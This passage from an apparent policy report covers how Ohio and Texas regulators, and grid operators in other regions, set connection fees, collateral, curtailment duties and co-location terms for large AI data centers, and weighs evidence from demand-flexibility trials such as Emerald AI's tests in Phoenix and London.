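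Manufacturers do not pay under this tariff, whereas the companies' settlement would have covered any manufacturer that added more than 50 MW at a constrained site. Manufacturers still worry about the precedent, and asked in their appeal, "Which type of business is next on the utility's chopping block?", as quoted in The Highland County Press' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working*.

The Consumers' Counsel filed a brief defending the tariff on March 24, 2026, Scioto Post reported. The Buckeye Institute wants the court to reverse the tariff and the state to tell utilities to design rates that accommodate large customers able to vary their demand. The case was still pending that month, according to The Center Square's *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). If the court requires measurable differences in cost, AEP Ohio may have to extend the terms to other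 large customers or produce the study that its opponents say is missing.

PUCO had left the effect of data centers on the default electricity rate for a later case. Ohioans who do not choose a supplier pay this rate, which the utility sets through wholesale auctions. Power companies bid higher in those auctions if a huge data center might join the default service without warning. In August 2026, the commission ordered data centers to notify AEP Ohio before they increase their use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026). According to a commission release carried by the Athens Independent, apparently about the same order, the aim is to keep the cost of serving a data center from affecting others on the default rate.

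Later that month, five data center companies were funding $8.4 million in aid to help about 21,000 Ohioans pay their electricity bills (Shillcock, 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*). The tariff terms in PUCO's order do not require such a contribution.

### From 30,000 MW of requests to 5,642 MW of contracts

When the tariff took effect in the summer of 2025, everyone in the queue had 45 days to request a formal study and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000. Applicants had to name a site that they owned, leased or had an option to buy, and say how much power they wanted and when. AEP Ohio aimed to finish each study within 45 days, or 60 if the project needed regional transmission upgrades. After receiving a plan for service, the developer had 60 days to sign. The developer also had to promise to repay all of AEP Ohio's construction costs if it canceled the project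 or delayed it by more than a year.

Developers requested studies for 13,022.7 MW at 36 sites and eventually signed contracts for 5,642 MW. AEP Ohio gave these figures to PUCO in a letter dated February 12, 2026, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. About 57% of the capacity dropped out in the widely reported fall from 30,000 MW to about 13,000 MW, and about 57% of the remainder dropped out before developers signed contracts. Less than a fifth of the original capacity was left.

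AEP Ohio credits the tariff with "effectively filtering" out speculative projects, in a statement quoted in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). That is probably right for much of the first drop. A $100,000 fee is trivial for a company planning to spend billions on a data center, so many of the companies that left were probably unsure of their plans, had no site or had filed several requests for one project. But they also knew the terms of the later contract, and some may have left because of them.

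The second fall is harder to interpret. These developers had sites and had paid for studies when they saw the contract and AEP Ohio's plan for supplying them. Some may have found the minimum charges or collateral too expensive. Others may have disliked the connection date, failed to find a tenant or chosen another state. AEP Ohio's totals do not separate these reasons, and there is no similar utility with unchanged terms that could serve as a comparison.

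The manufacturers argue that the 30,000 MW was never a realistic forecast. AEP Ohio itself had told the commission that much of it might not appear and that the purpose of the case was to find out how much would. So the fall does not show that the tariff stopped 24,000 MW of data centers from being built.

The utility's next forecast has also been too high so far. In September 2025, before anyone had signed a contract, AEP (2025) gave PJM a forecast of 11.1 GW. This was 85% of the 13 GW in study requests, matching the tariff's highest minimum charge. The manufacturers said the forecast was at least 3.3 GW too high and would raise the payments that keep enough power plants available, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Within days, AEP Ohio reported signed contracts for about half of the 11.1 GW. More developers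 may sign later, but the minimum charge makes the forecast more reliable only for customers already bound to pay it.

The signed contracts are better evidence of leverage. Developers contracted for 5,642 MW, equal to 60% of AEP Ohio's 2023 peak, on terms that the largest data center companies had opposed for more than a year. About 4,842 MW of this is in central Ohio, where PUCO had found that the network could not reliably serve anything beyond the agreements made before the freeze. Customers there committed to years of payments for power that depends on new transmission lines.

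The terms they accepted, though, cost little for a company that has good credit and is confident of using the power it reserves. The companies had also offered milder versions of most of these terms in their own settlement. A rule restricting how they trained or released AI models would burden even a customer that used every megawatt it reserved, and the Ohio contracts are not evidence of how many developers would sign under such a rule.

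## Texas's large-load law and its rules, 2025–2026

The Texas legislature set terms by statute for every kind of large load in ERCOT's region. According to BillTrack50, Senate Bill 6 passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 103 to 25, and took effect on June 20, 2025. Because the law covers factories as well as data centers, it avoids the main legal objection to Ohio's tariff, which came from one utility and applied only to data centers.

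The law left the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set most of the numbers. The commission published its co-location rule in April 2026 and adopted connection standards in September. It has until December 31, 2026 to change how customers share transmission costs.

### What an applicant has to show and pay

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires the commission to write connection standards that "support business development" while limiting stranded costs and keeping the grid reliable. The standards apply when a new or expanded connection would take a site's total load above 75 MW, so a data center that uses 50 MW and wants another 30 MW has to meet them. The commission may lower the threshold if it finds this necessary, but may not raise it.

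An applicant pays a flat fee of at least $100,000 for the utility's initial screening study, and pays again if it later asks for more capacity. The utility credits any unused part of the first fee toward the applicant's later obligations at the same site. The minimum fee comes to about $1,330 per megawatt for a 75 MW load and $100 per megawatt for a 1,000 MW load.

The applicant must also show that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest that the commission accepts. It must tell the utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar" request elsewhere in Texas whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. It can leave out commercially sensitive details, and the utility may share the information only with the commission and ERCOT.

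This disclosure should help ERCOT find projects that appear in its queue two or three times. But the duty covers only requests "in this state", so a developer that applies in both Texas and Ohio for a single data center doesn't have to disclose the Ohio application. Some of the load in ERCOT's forecasts may therefore still be built elsewhere. The law also requires the commission to decide which large loads ERCOT should count when it plans new lines and checks whether there will be enough power plants.

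Finally, the customer must make a financial commitment toward the transmission equipment it needs. This can be security at a set amount per megawatt, a direct contribution to construction costs, or advance payment for major equipment. Large loads must also contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them, though the statute does not require them to pay all of it. City-owned utilities and electric cooperatives can add their own requirements.

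### From the March draft to the September rule

On March 12, 2026, the commission voted to publish a draft rule on how much money an applicant would have to put at risk. Boldt (2026), in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, a client alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a nonrefundable fee and a separate security requirement, each of $50,000 per megawatt. The customer could recover the security, but only in part if the project failed. Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (2026) adds that a customer would have had to operate for five years to get a full refund and would have forfeited 80% of its security if it withdrew.

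Under the draft, the developer of a 100 MW data center would pay a $5 million fee and post $5 million of security. If it withdrew, it would get back $1 million of the $10 million. At 1,000 MW, it would lose $90 million. These are large sums for a speculator with a lease and a plan, but not for a company about to spend billions of dollars on chips. In the earlier Ohio illustration, a 100 MW data center without a strong credit rating had to post nearly $40 million in collateral.

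The commission adopted a much milder version of the draft rules on September 18, 2026, during the governor's pause on new data center connections. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission removed the non-refundable fee and extended the deadlines for starting to take power. *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026) gives most of the final terms, and Compute Law Blog (2026) gives the draft's study fees.

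| | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable fee | $50,000 per MW | None |
| Study fee | $100,000 or $300,000, depending on size | $100,000 |
| Refundable security | $50,000 per MW | Still required |
| Delay before the utility must report unused capacity to ERCOT | 6 months | 24 months |
| Security held against unused capacity | Customer gets 20% back | Customer gets back whatever is left after unpaid bills |

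Novaknown's account of the final rule does not give the security per megawatt or say whether the rule keeps the five-year test. But the change in how the security is refunded matters more than the amount. Under the draft, a customer that owed nothing would still have lost most of its security. Under the final rule, the utility has 60 days after reporting unused capacity to deduct what the customer owes and return the rest.

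Like large customers, the power company NRG (2025) wanted changes. In October 2025, it suggested that customers pay the full cost of their own connection facilities and post fully refundable security of perhaps $10,000 per megawatt. The reasoning is that if a customer has already paid for its own wires, others have less to pay for if it leaves.

Utilities objected that the draft would have required them to subtract the fees and forfeited security from the rate base on which they earn their return. Greenberg Traurig warned of "a potentially significant loss of earnings". At an illustrative return of 7%, $50 million in fees from a single 1,000 MW customer would have cost the utility $3.5 million a year in profit. The commission dropped the requirement, which would also have lowered other customers' bills.

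The fees came down in stages. E&E News' *Texas floats plan to ease data center approvals* reports that commission chairman Thomas Gleeson's March draft set lower fees than an earlier version. *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026) reports that in June the commission cut the non-refundable fees for the first group of projects that ERCOT would study together. The September rule removed them for everyone.

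The commission said it set the study fee low because it does not yet know what the studies cost. In a passage quoted by Novaknown, it said it might change the amount "as more data becomes available". This reason does not explain why the commission dropped the much larger fee per megawatt.

There is a good case for the longer deadline, because large transformers take so long to arrive that many serious developers would have missed a six-month one. But it also lets a project that will never be finished hold capacity for two years past its schedule before the utility has to report it. The two years run from the schedule for the whole project, so missing a stage does not give a developer another two years.

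ERCOT's queue had reached 474 GW by then, and demand that strong gave the commission leverage. It probably could have insisted on stricter terms without running short of applicants, but its instruction to support business development gave it a reason to favor investment instead.

### Who has to cut demand in an emergency

Texas was also worried about running out of power. ERCOT declares an energy emergency alert when its reserves run low. As a last resort, it orders utilities to disconnect customers, which it calls firm load shed and most people call rolling blackouts.

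Senate Bill 6 created two mandatory ways to reduce large customers' demand before or during such blackouts, plus a paid one. The first applies to customers under the 75 MW standards that have backup generators able to supply at least half of their demand but unable to export power to the grid. It works in four steps:

1. The customer tells its utility about the generators, and the utility tells ERCOT.
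2. ERCOT sets the point, before or during an energy emergency alert, at which it may warn these customers that an order could follow.
3. ERCOT uses up the other help available through its market, except services that keep the grid's frequency stable.
4. ERCOT may then direct the utility to require the customer either to run its generators or to cut its demand.

The data center therefore receives the order through its utility. It could run its generators to keep its computers working while drawing less from the grid. But the law does not exempt anyone from emissions limits, so a data center whose permit did not allow its generators to run would have to cut demand instead.

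The second duty covers customers connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial sites and critical natural gas facilities. The section creating this duty has no 75 MW minimum. Before connecting a customer, the utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for curtailing that customer during firm load shed. A Texas Legislature analysis of the bill describes this as requiring large customers to install the equipment. The utility must coordinate the curtailment with the customer where feasible, but it does not need the customer's consent.

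Under the paid arrangement, customers of at least 75 MW would compete to sell ERCOT reductions in their electricity use ahead of an expected emergency. They would get at least 24 hours' notice and would have to keep their use down until the alert ended or ERCOT could safely let them resume.

| | Backup generator order | Firm load shed | Paid reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Customers with enough backup generation | Most new customers at transmission voltage | Volunteers that ERCOT selects |
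| When | After ERCOT has used other market services | During ordered blackouts | When ERCOT expects an emergency |
| Notice in the law | "Reasonable" | None specified | At least 24 hours |
| Payment in the law | None | None | Set by competition |

A data center with backup generators can also join the paid service, unless it already cuts its demand when wholesale prices rise or sells ERCOT another reliability service. These exclusions keep ERCOT from paying for reductions it would have got anyway. According to *Now What?*, a summary the law firm Lloyd Gosselink wrote after September 2025, the commission had opened a project to set up the service, but nobody had filed anything in it.

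The law also requires ERCOT to account for backup generator orders and paid reductions in demand when it calculates emergency price adjustments. Otherwise, when a large customer disconnects, the drop in demand could lower the wholesale price just when power is scarcest, giving power plants less reason to run.

An earlier House version of the bill would have let a load of more than 75 MW move ahead in the queue if its owner made a binding commitment, for at least ten years, to cut demand or switch to backup power on ERCOT's orders. Another route would have required enough on-site generation to serve the customer's full load within 180 days of connection. The final law includes neither route. New customers took on emergency duties without getting a faster connection in return, which suggests that legislators thought the right to connect was valuable enough by itself.

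How quickly an AI data center can cut demand without losing work remains an open technical question, but new sites will have equipment for cutting their demand from outside regardless. In principle, a switch that can disconnect a data center in a blackout could also disconnect one whose AI systems were dangerous, but Senate Bill 6 gives utilities and ERCOT no authority to use it for that purpose.

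A sudden disconnection can itself endanger the grid. If many data centers switch to backup power at once after a brief voltage dip, generation far exceeds demand. On July 9, 2026, the commission unanimously approved rules for keeping facilities connected through such disturbances. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) also describes a dispute over whether ERCOT has authority over retail customers.

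### Approval for a data center beside a power plant

Some developers want to avoid the wait for new transmission lines by building next to an existing power plant. In what Texas calls a net metering arrangement, the data center uses the plant's output directly, and only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center consumes flows to or from the grid. This can be much faster, but it may also leave a plant that had been serving everyone serving only one customer.

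Senate Bill 6 requires a new large load to get approval before sharing the grid connection of an existing power plant that ERCOT had registered as stand-alone by September 1, 2025. A plant is exempt if its original registration included a large load on the site, or if the data center's parent company already controlled the plant at the start of 2025.

The plant's owner notifies ERCOT. Once ERCOT has all the information it needs, it has 120 days to study how removing the plant's output would affect the grid. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions. If the commission hasn't acted by then, the arrangement goes ahead. A developer with complete paperwork should have an answer within about six months, although its data center may still need other studies and permits.

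As a compulsory condition, a plant that was supplying the grid with dispatchable capacity (power it can produce on request) must still offer at least that much when ERCOT expects an emergency. The commission may also require the data center to reduce its load during certain events, or set conditions that protect other customers from the cost of transmission equipment that the arrangement leaves underused. The commission must review any open-ended conditions at least every five years.

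These conditions must be "necessary to maintain system reliability". A rule requiring the operator to test its AI models would not meet that standard unless someone showed that the testing affected the grid.

The House version would have let ERCOT decide, with an appeal to the commission, and would have required the local utility's consent. The final law gives the decision to the commission and lets the utility object for reasonable cause. The Texas Register (2026) records a long argument over which utility may object when one company connects the power plant and another has the right to serve the area. The Data Center Coalition wanted only the company that physically connected the data center to take part. The commission let both utilities take part and gave them ten days to object after ERCOT files its study.

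The city utilities and cooperatives said the commission could not approve an arrangement in which someone else sold power to a data center in their areas, because they have the sole right to serve those areas. The commission declined to settle this in advance and will decide case by case.

The law allows only the commission, ERCOT, the connecting utilities and the parties to the arrangement to take part in the proceeding. Ohio's tariff case was open to a much wider group.

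### The wind farm case

In an early test, Crusoe, the company behind OpenAI's Abilene campus, wanted to add a second data center, of 260 MW, beside a 265.5 MW wind farm. The two data centers would together use about 525 MW, roughly twice the wind farm's maximum output. The commission approved the arrangement in an order dated July 23, 2026, on conditions that Utility Dive describes in detail.

Crusoe and Ensign, the customer that will operate the data center, argued that forcing the second data center offline in an emergency would be disproportionate. They said an earlier order already required the first one to shut down, which would free up capacity equal to the wind farm's entire output.

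The commission disagreed, concluding that leaving the second data center online would defeat the purpose of making the wind farm's capacity available. For example, suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when ERCOT runs short. With both data centers running, the site uses all of that and takes another 325 MW from the grid. If only the first shuts down, the second still uses the whole 200 MW and takes 60 MW more from the grid. If both shut down, the grid gets the 200 MW.

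The new data center must be able to cut its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, using a breaker to disconnect it physically if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", and the data center's operator can volunteer to respond within ten minutes. The operator may not earn money from demand response programs tied to the arrangement, because the commission treated the ability to shut down as a condition of sharing the plant's connection.

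The law's mandatory condition concerns dispatchable capacity, and a wind farm cannot produce power on request, so the order probably rests on the commission's discretionary power to make a co-located customer reduce its load. If so, the commission chose to be strict. It largely accepted ERCOT's proposed conditions, which an administrative law judge had recommended and Gleeson had revised.

Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, said the order was not a "death blow" to co-location but meant that such projects now essentially need full backup, enough to run the data center off the grid for a meaningful period. He called this an "untested assumption". Texas Competitive Power Advocates and the gas producer BKV warned that the conditions could discourage other projects. The commission's staff replied that the law gave the two no standing, and the final order did not address their argument.

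Crusoe pursued a site where it might have to turn everything off, but it opposed that condition and may still reject the result, since the order does not oblige it to build. In a harder case, still pending, Amazon and the power company Vistra want to build a data center campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, southwest of Fort Worth. A nuclear plant runs steadily in almost any weather, so the grid loses more when a private customer takes its output.

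### Four summer peaks

Connection fees and security cover only part of what a data center may cost. Masum (2026) reports in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* that Texas would make large users pay for the wires that connect them, but that it was still undecided in August 2026 whether they must also pay directly for the wider grid work they require.

Texas now divides the cost of its transmission network according to use during the four coincident peaks, the 15 minutes of highest demand across ERCOT in each of June, July, August and September. Each large customer's average use in those four intervals determines its transmission charges for the whole year.

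Suppose, for illustration, that transmission costs $60 per kilowatt per year. A 200 MW data center that runs steadily pays $12 million. If it cuts its use to 50 MW in all four 15-minute intervals, it pays $3 million. Those intervals total one hour, but nobody knows in advance which ones will count, so in practice the data center would need to cut back on many hot afternoons. The network costs the same as before, so other customers have to make up the $9 million difference.

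The method sensibly encourages large customers to use less power at the peak, which may reduce Texas's need for new lines. But avoiding the peak does not reduce the cost of existing lines, and a data center that uses 200 MW on nearly all other days of the year depends heavily on them.

Senate Bill 6 required the commission to start a review within 90 days and to amend its rules by the end of 2026. The commission must consider alternatives such as peaks in several seasons, longer intervals, or customers' energy use in peak periods, and decide how much of the charge no customer should be able to avoid. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, another law firm's summary, presents the review as one way the law would move costs toward large customers.

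A proposal that BTW Media reported in July 2026 would go further by making large customers pay transmission charges as soon as their capacity became available, even if the data center was not yet running. At the illustrative price above, a 200 MW data center that opened a year late could owe up to $12 million for that year.

The proposal would work much like Ohio's minimum demand charge. Senate Bill 6 does not require such a charge, and the September rule gives developers two years before the utility has to report their unused capacity. If the commission adopts the proposal, developers will at least no longer be able to hold that capacity almost for free.

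## Trials and estimates of how far data centers can cut demand, 2025–2026

Texas can order many new data centers to cut their demand in an emergency. How much this disrupts an AI operator depends on how deep the cut is, how long it lasts and what the computers are doing. In 2025, researchers at Duke University estimated how much more demand American grids could take if new customers used less power during the hours of greatest strain. Companies have since tested such cuts on working AI chips. Trials in Phoenix and London met every target, but they used clusters about a thousandth the size of a 100 MW data center, and neither involved a complete shutdown.

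### Ways to draw less from the grid

A data center can reduce its demand on the grid by computing less or by supplying its own power. To compute less, an operator can cap the power of each chip, which makes it run more slowly. It can also give a job fewer chips or pause it. Each of these methods makes the job finish later. Before a training job pauses, software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, so that training can resume from the same place.

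Moving work to another site keeps it on schedule if that site has spare chips. This suits inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests), because users won't wait three hours for an answer but may not notice if it comes from another state.

Batteries and backup generators let a data center draw less power from the grid while its computers run as before. Batteries typically last two to four hours, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a report on the London trial by its partners, Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. Generators can run for as long as their fuel lasts and their permits allow.

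How far a data center can cut demand depends heavily on its mix of work. *Rethinking Load Growth*, the Duke study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that training accounts for 30% of an AI model's annual energy footprint and inference for 60%. Some inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, can wait, but a chatbot's replies cannot.

### The Duke estimate

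Utilities build grids for the few hours of highest demand, which leaves much of the equipment underused the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues studied 22 areas that cover 95% of the country's peak demand and found that average demand was about 53% of the peak. They then calculated how much constant new demand this unused capacity could serve.

For each area, the study set the limits at the highest summer and winter demand between 2016 and 2024. It added the same amount of new demand to every hour and counted anything above the limit as energy the new customers would have to give up. It then adjusted the amount added until the new customers gave up, on average over the nine years, a chosen share of the energy they could have used in a year.

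Suppose an area's highest summer demand was 100 GW, and data centers add 10 GW. The data centers can run at full power when existing customers use 90 GW or less, but when they use 94 GW, the data centers have to cut 4 of their 10 GW to keep total demand at 100 GW.

| Share of new customers' energy cut | New demand the grids could add | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut | Equivalent hours of full shutdown |
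|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 22 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 44 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 88 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 438 |

The last column is the percentage multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. The smallest addition, 76 GW, equals about a tenth of national peak demand. At the 0.5% rate, PJM could add 18 GW and ERCOT 10 GW. ERCOT's 10 GW is only about 2% of the 474 GW of connection requests it had received by September 2026.

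Advocates sometimes describe the required cuts as milder than they are. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) cites studies as showing that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 GW. A quarter is about the average depth in the Duke results, but of the 177 hours of cuts at the 0.5% rate, about 71 require new customers to give up more than a quarter of their demand, and 22 require more than half. A site that could slow its computing by only 25% would need batteries or generators to cover the rest of a deeper cut. These figures are averages over nine years, so a year of extreme weather could be considerably worse.

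Local transmission is a bigger problem for the estimate. Norris and colleagues compared total demand with past peaks and did not simulate power flows on individual lines. They warn that a large data center could overload nearby lines even when the area as a whole has spare capacity, and that their results "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of what the system can add. Central Ohio had this kind of shortage because AEP Ohio lacked the lines to bring in more power.

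The study understates spare generating capacity in one respect, because it does not count the reserve power plants that grid operators keep beyond what past peaks required. Its estimate is best read as a rough measure of that capacity, since it does not show where a data center could connect to the grid.

### Phoenix and London

Emerald AI sells software that controls the power use of AI chips. Its trials in an Oracle data center in Phoenix and a Nebius data center in London provide the most detailed evidence on how cutting power use affects AI workloads.

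| | Phoenix, May 2025 | London, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 NVIDIA A100s | 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultras |
| Approximate power | 100 kW, at 400 W per chip | 130 kW |
| Size of cut | 25% in the main tests | 10% to 40% |
| Length of cut | 3 hours in the main tests | Up to 10 hours |
| Speed | 15 minutes to ramp down | 30% within 40 seconds |
| What the software knew | Each job's power use, measured beforehand | Nothing about when jobs would start or finish |

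In Phoenix, the local utilities set the requirements, and Emerald AI timed the two main cuts to coincide with peaks in the utilities' demand. It had sorted the jobs into four tiers. Jobs in the strictest tier could not lose any speed, while those in the other three could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their speed on average over three to six hours. All 212 jobs in the 33 experiments stayed within their limits.

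That result is less impressive for the most flexible jobs, since a training run could fall to half speed and still count as a success. In one mix of jobs, 20 of the 32 machines were running work that could be slowed that much. Another mix was harder, because 14 machines were running inference that the software had to leave alone. If every machine drew the same power, the other 18 would have to cut theirs by 44% to lower the total by 25%.

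In London, the network company National Grid and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, sent 22 requests without telling Emerald AI in advance what they would be. One recreated the surge in demand when British football viewers switch on their kettles, and another recreated the sudden loss of two power plants after a lightning strike in 2019. The highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance during a long cut. Lower-priority jobs absorbed most of the slowdown. Emerald AI and Nebius had chosen the jobs as typical examples, so the trial did not test how paying customers would react to a delay.

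Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) also report a trial in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* in which they shifted 10% of live inference traffic from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois during a winter peak on Dominion Energy's network. A region-wide shortage would require moving much more traffic, and other data centers might be trying to move theirs at the same time.

The people running these trials had a stake in the result. Emerald AI's staff wrote most of both papers, with co-authors from NVIDIA, EPRI and the utilities. The venture arms of National Grid and NVIDIA have invested in the company, according to Transport and Energy's *AI infrastructure demonstration aims to prove flexibility* (2026). *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that Emerald AI raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion. The surprise requests in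 London and Nebius's own power meters make it unlikely that the measured cuts were wrong, so the investments are more a reason for caution about claims that the method will work equally well on a huge campus.

Larger tests are starting to appear. CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, an essay whose author advises Emerald AI, describes a 70 MW testbed where the data center company Verrus demonstrated fast cuts in demand, but without using AI chips. National Grid names Aurora, a data center of nearly 100 MW in Virginia, as a future site for Emerald AI's software. Aurora should be a much better test of whether the method works at scale, particularly if one training job occupies most of the site, leaving little low-priority work to pause.

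Some companies already cut demand under arrangements with utilities. Norris and colleagues list Google data centers in Oregon, Nebraska, the southeastern United States, Europe and Taiwan that have reduced non-urgent computing when the grid was under stress, but do not give the reductions in megawatts. By 2023, cryptocurrency miners in Texas had registered more than 750 MW of demand for ERCOT to control. One mining company has at times cut its load by 95%, and in one month it earned more from such programs than from mining Bitcoin. But miners can stop at almost any moment without letting down a customer, so their cuts are weak evidence of how far AI data centers can reduce demand.

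### When the order is to shut down completely

Neither the Phoenix nor the London trial cut demand by more than 40%, but some customers can be required to cut much more. In Britain, a non-firm customer may have to give up all of its grid power during a fault, usually without compensation. The Texas order requires Crusoe's second data center to be able to shed its whole load within 30 minutes.

An operator cannot meet an order like that by slowing low-priority jobs. It has to stop everything, move urgent work elsewhere or run the site on its own power. A training run can save a checkpoint before a planned stop of a few hours and finish later. A service with millions of users needs enough spare chips at other sites or enough backup power to keep running. Many AI operators can therefore meet a duty to make partial cuts with software alone, but a duty to disconnect usually also requires equipment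 or a second site.

### What 40 hours of cuts would cost

A 100 MW data center running at full power all year uses 876,000 MWh. Cutting its demand by 25% for 40 hours would reduce that by 1,000 MWh, or 0.11%. If computing falls in proportion to power, the site would lose as much computing as if it shut down completely for 10 hours.

If each megawatt of computing earned a hypothetical $10 million a year, the site would earn $1 billion a year, or about $1,140 per MWh, and the cuts would cost it $1.14 million. Connecting a year earlier would bring in up to $1 billion in revenue.

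The comparison holds at other prices too. Seven years of these cuts would add up to 70 hours of lost computing, which a site would make up by opening three days earlier. Because grid connections take years, accepting the cuts in exchange for an earlier connection looks very good for the operator. Even at the Duke study's 1% rate, seven years of cuts would add up to the equivalent of about 26 days at full power.

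The actual loss could be smaller. Colangelo and colleagues found that capping chips' power slightly below normal slowed most jobs only a little, but that deeper caps slowed them more and that the early stage of model training slowed more than other work. An operator could also use batteries to avoid any loss. Covering a 25 MW cut for three hours would take 75 MWh of usable storage, and a ten-hour cut would take 250 MWh.

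The loss would be greater if the cuts broke promises to customers. *The Texas Flex* (Rhodes and Weber, 2026) cites a study in which some ERCOT customers valued lost power at about $667,000 per MWh, more than 130 times the cap on wholesale prices. At that value, the 1,000 MWh would be worth $667 million. The figure is a poor guide to ordinary AI work, because a 100 MW site would have to produce $584 billion of value a year to average that much per MWh. It might be closer for a few critical services, but an operator would protect those first.

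### Earlier power in exchange for control

Grid operators have begun to formally offer data centers access to the grid on the condition that their supply can be cut. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, normally requires customers to line up enough generation to serve their load, and the upgrades needed to connect that generation can take years. Under SPP's new "conditional high impact large load service", a data center can use spare transmission capacity for up to seven years while it arranges firm service. SPP can cut the data center's supply during grid emergencies, Utility Dive reports, or in "other unforeseen conditions", according to Energy Central. FERC approved the service in early June 2026.

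SPP also has a 90-day study process for large loads that come with new or planned generation. FERC approved the process in January. It covers loads of 50 MW or more, among others, according to *The HILLs Have Ayes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wright & Talisman. An SPP director said the motive for these changes was "speed to reliable power".

ERCOT's version deals with the local limits that the Duke study left out. ERCOT has begun to study large loads in batches and tell each project how many megawatts the local network can reliably supply in each of the first six years. Willkie's *ERCOT Approves Implementing New Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) expects many projects to be guaranteed far less than they want. To use more, a project can register as a "provisional controllable load resource". It may then draw up to its full demand when the lines have room. When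 they do not, ERCOT's dispatch system can reduce the part above the guarantee, using instructions it sends every five minutes.

In an illustrative case, a 600 MW data center might be guaranteed 200 MW at first and 600 MW in the sixth year. Without the new category, it would run at 200 MW until the upgrades were ready. The new category would let it use 600 MW in most hours, but ERCOT could cut as much as 400 MW. If the local lines were congested for 2,000 hours a year, the cost would be far higher than in the 40-hour example. A developer therefore needs to know how often those lines will be full, which nobody can guarantee.

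Nobody has operated under the ERCOT category yet. Developers who wanted it had to file a notarized declaration by July 10, 2026. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) allows 8 to 12 months to build the necessary systems, and eligible projects must plan to start no earlier than January 2028. Developers still have to commit to their projects, and ERCOT (2026) plans a June 2027 deadline for doing so. How many keep to their declarations after learning their guaranteed amounts will show how much operators are willing to give up for speed.

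The industry has asked for arrangements like this. In November 2025, Agentic Infra (2025), an advocate of flexible connections, proposed that ERCOT control new loads so that they could start right away rather than wait three to seven years or more for transmission. Emerald AI made a similar request in March 2026, and ERCOT proposed the provisional category in April. In September, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched an alliance to promote flexible data centers, which can help unlock "faster, larger connections", according to *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026). The alliance started with 18 members, according to *Data centers can be good citizens* by Emerald AI's chief executive (Sivaram, 2026).

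Some of these companies sell flexibility, so their enthusiasm is expected. But Google and other operators would have to give up control, and they appear willing to do so if they get power sooner. Crusoe's objection to its Texas order suggests that operators may not accept full shutdowns.

Grid operators also get only narrow control over data centers. An operator asks for a reduction in megawatts, and the data center decides whether to slow a training run, move users' requests or start a battery. CSIS proposes binding plans for these cuts, checked by meters, that leave the choice of technology to the site. ERCOT could enforce such a plan without knowing what a company is training. Its power to cut the flexible part of the load ends once new lines allow the customer to take firm service.

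## Tariffs in other states and their effect on household bills, 2025–2026

By May 2026, utilities in 36 states had adopted or proposed special terms for large loads. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* counts 51 approved tariffs and service rules and 26 awaiting approval. Their main purpose is to keep the cost of serving data centers off other customers' bills.

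There is little evidence that these tariffs keep household bills down. Most are too new to show up in billing data. Data centers can also raise the price of wholesale power, which a charge for wires does not lower.

### Longer contracts and higher thresholds

The most detailed recent comparison of terms is a survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle. It samples 55 tariffs and similar frameworks, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The median minimum contract length is 12 years among tariffs proposed since 2025, compared with five years among earlier ones.

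Thresholds in the sample run from 0.3 MW, low enough to cover a large supermarket, to 150 MW, high enough to exclude a 100 MW data center. In the national count, 56% of tariffs set a threshold above 20 MW, and 14% apply only to loads of 100 MW or more. Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that the average threshold has risen sharply since early 2025. This is probably because utilities wrote the newer tariffs with data centers in mind.

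The survey classes minimum contract lengths, minimum bills and collateral as established practice, and load ramps, exit fees and mandatory studies before service begins as still spreading. Some newer tariffs contain "hold-harmless" provisions, meant to show that existing customers are not subsidizing new ones. Kahrl and Frick's typical range of 75% to 90% remains the best guide to the size of the minimum bill.

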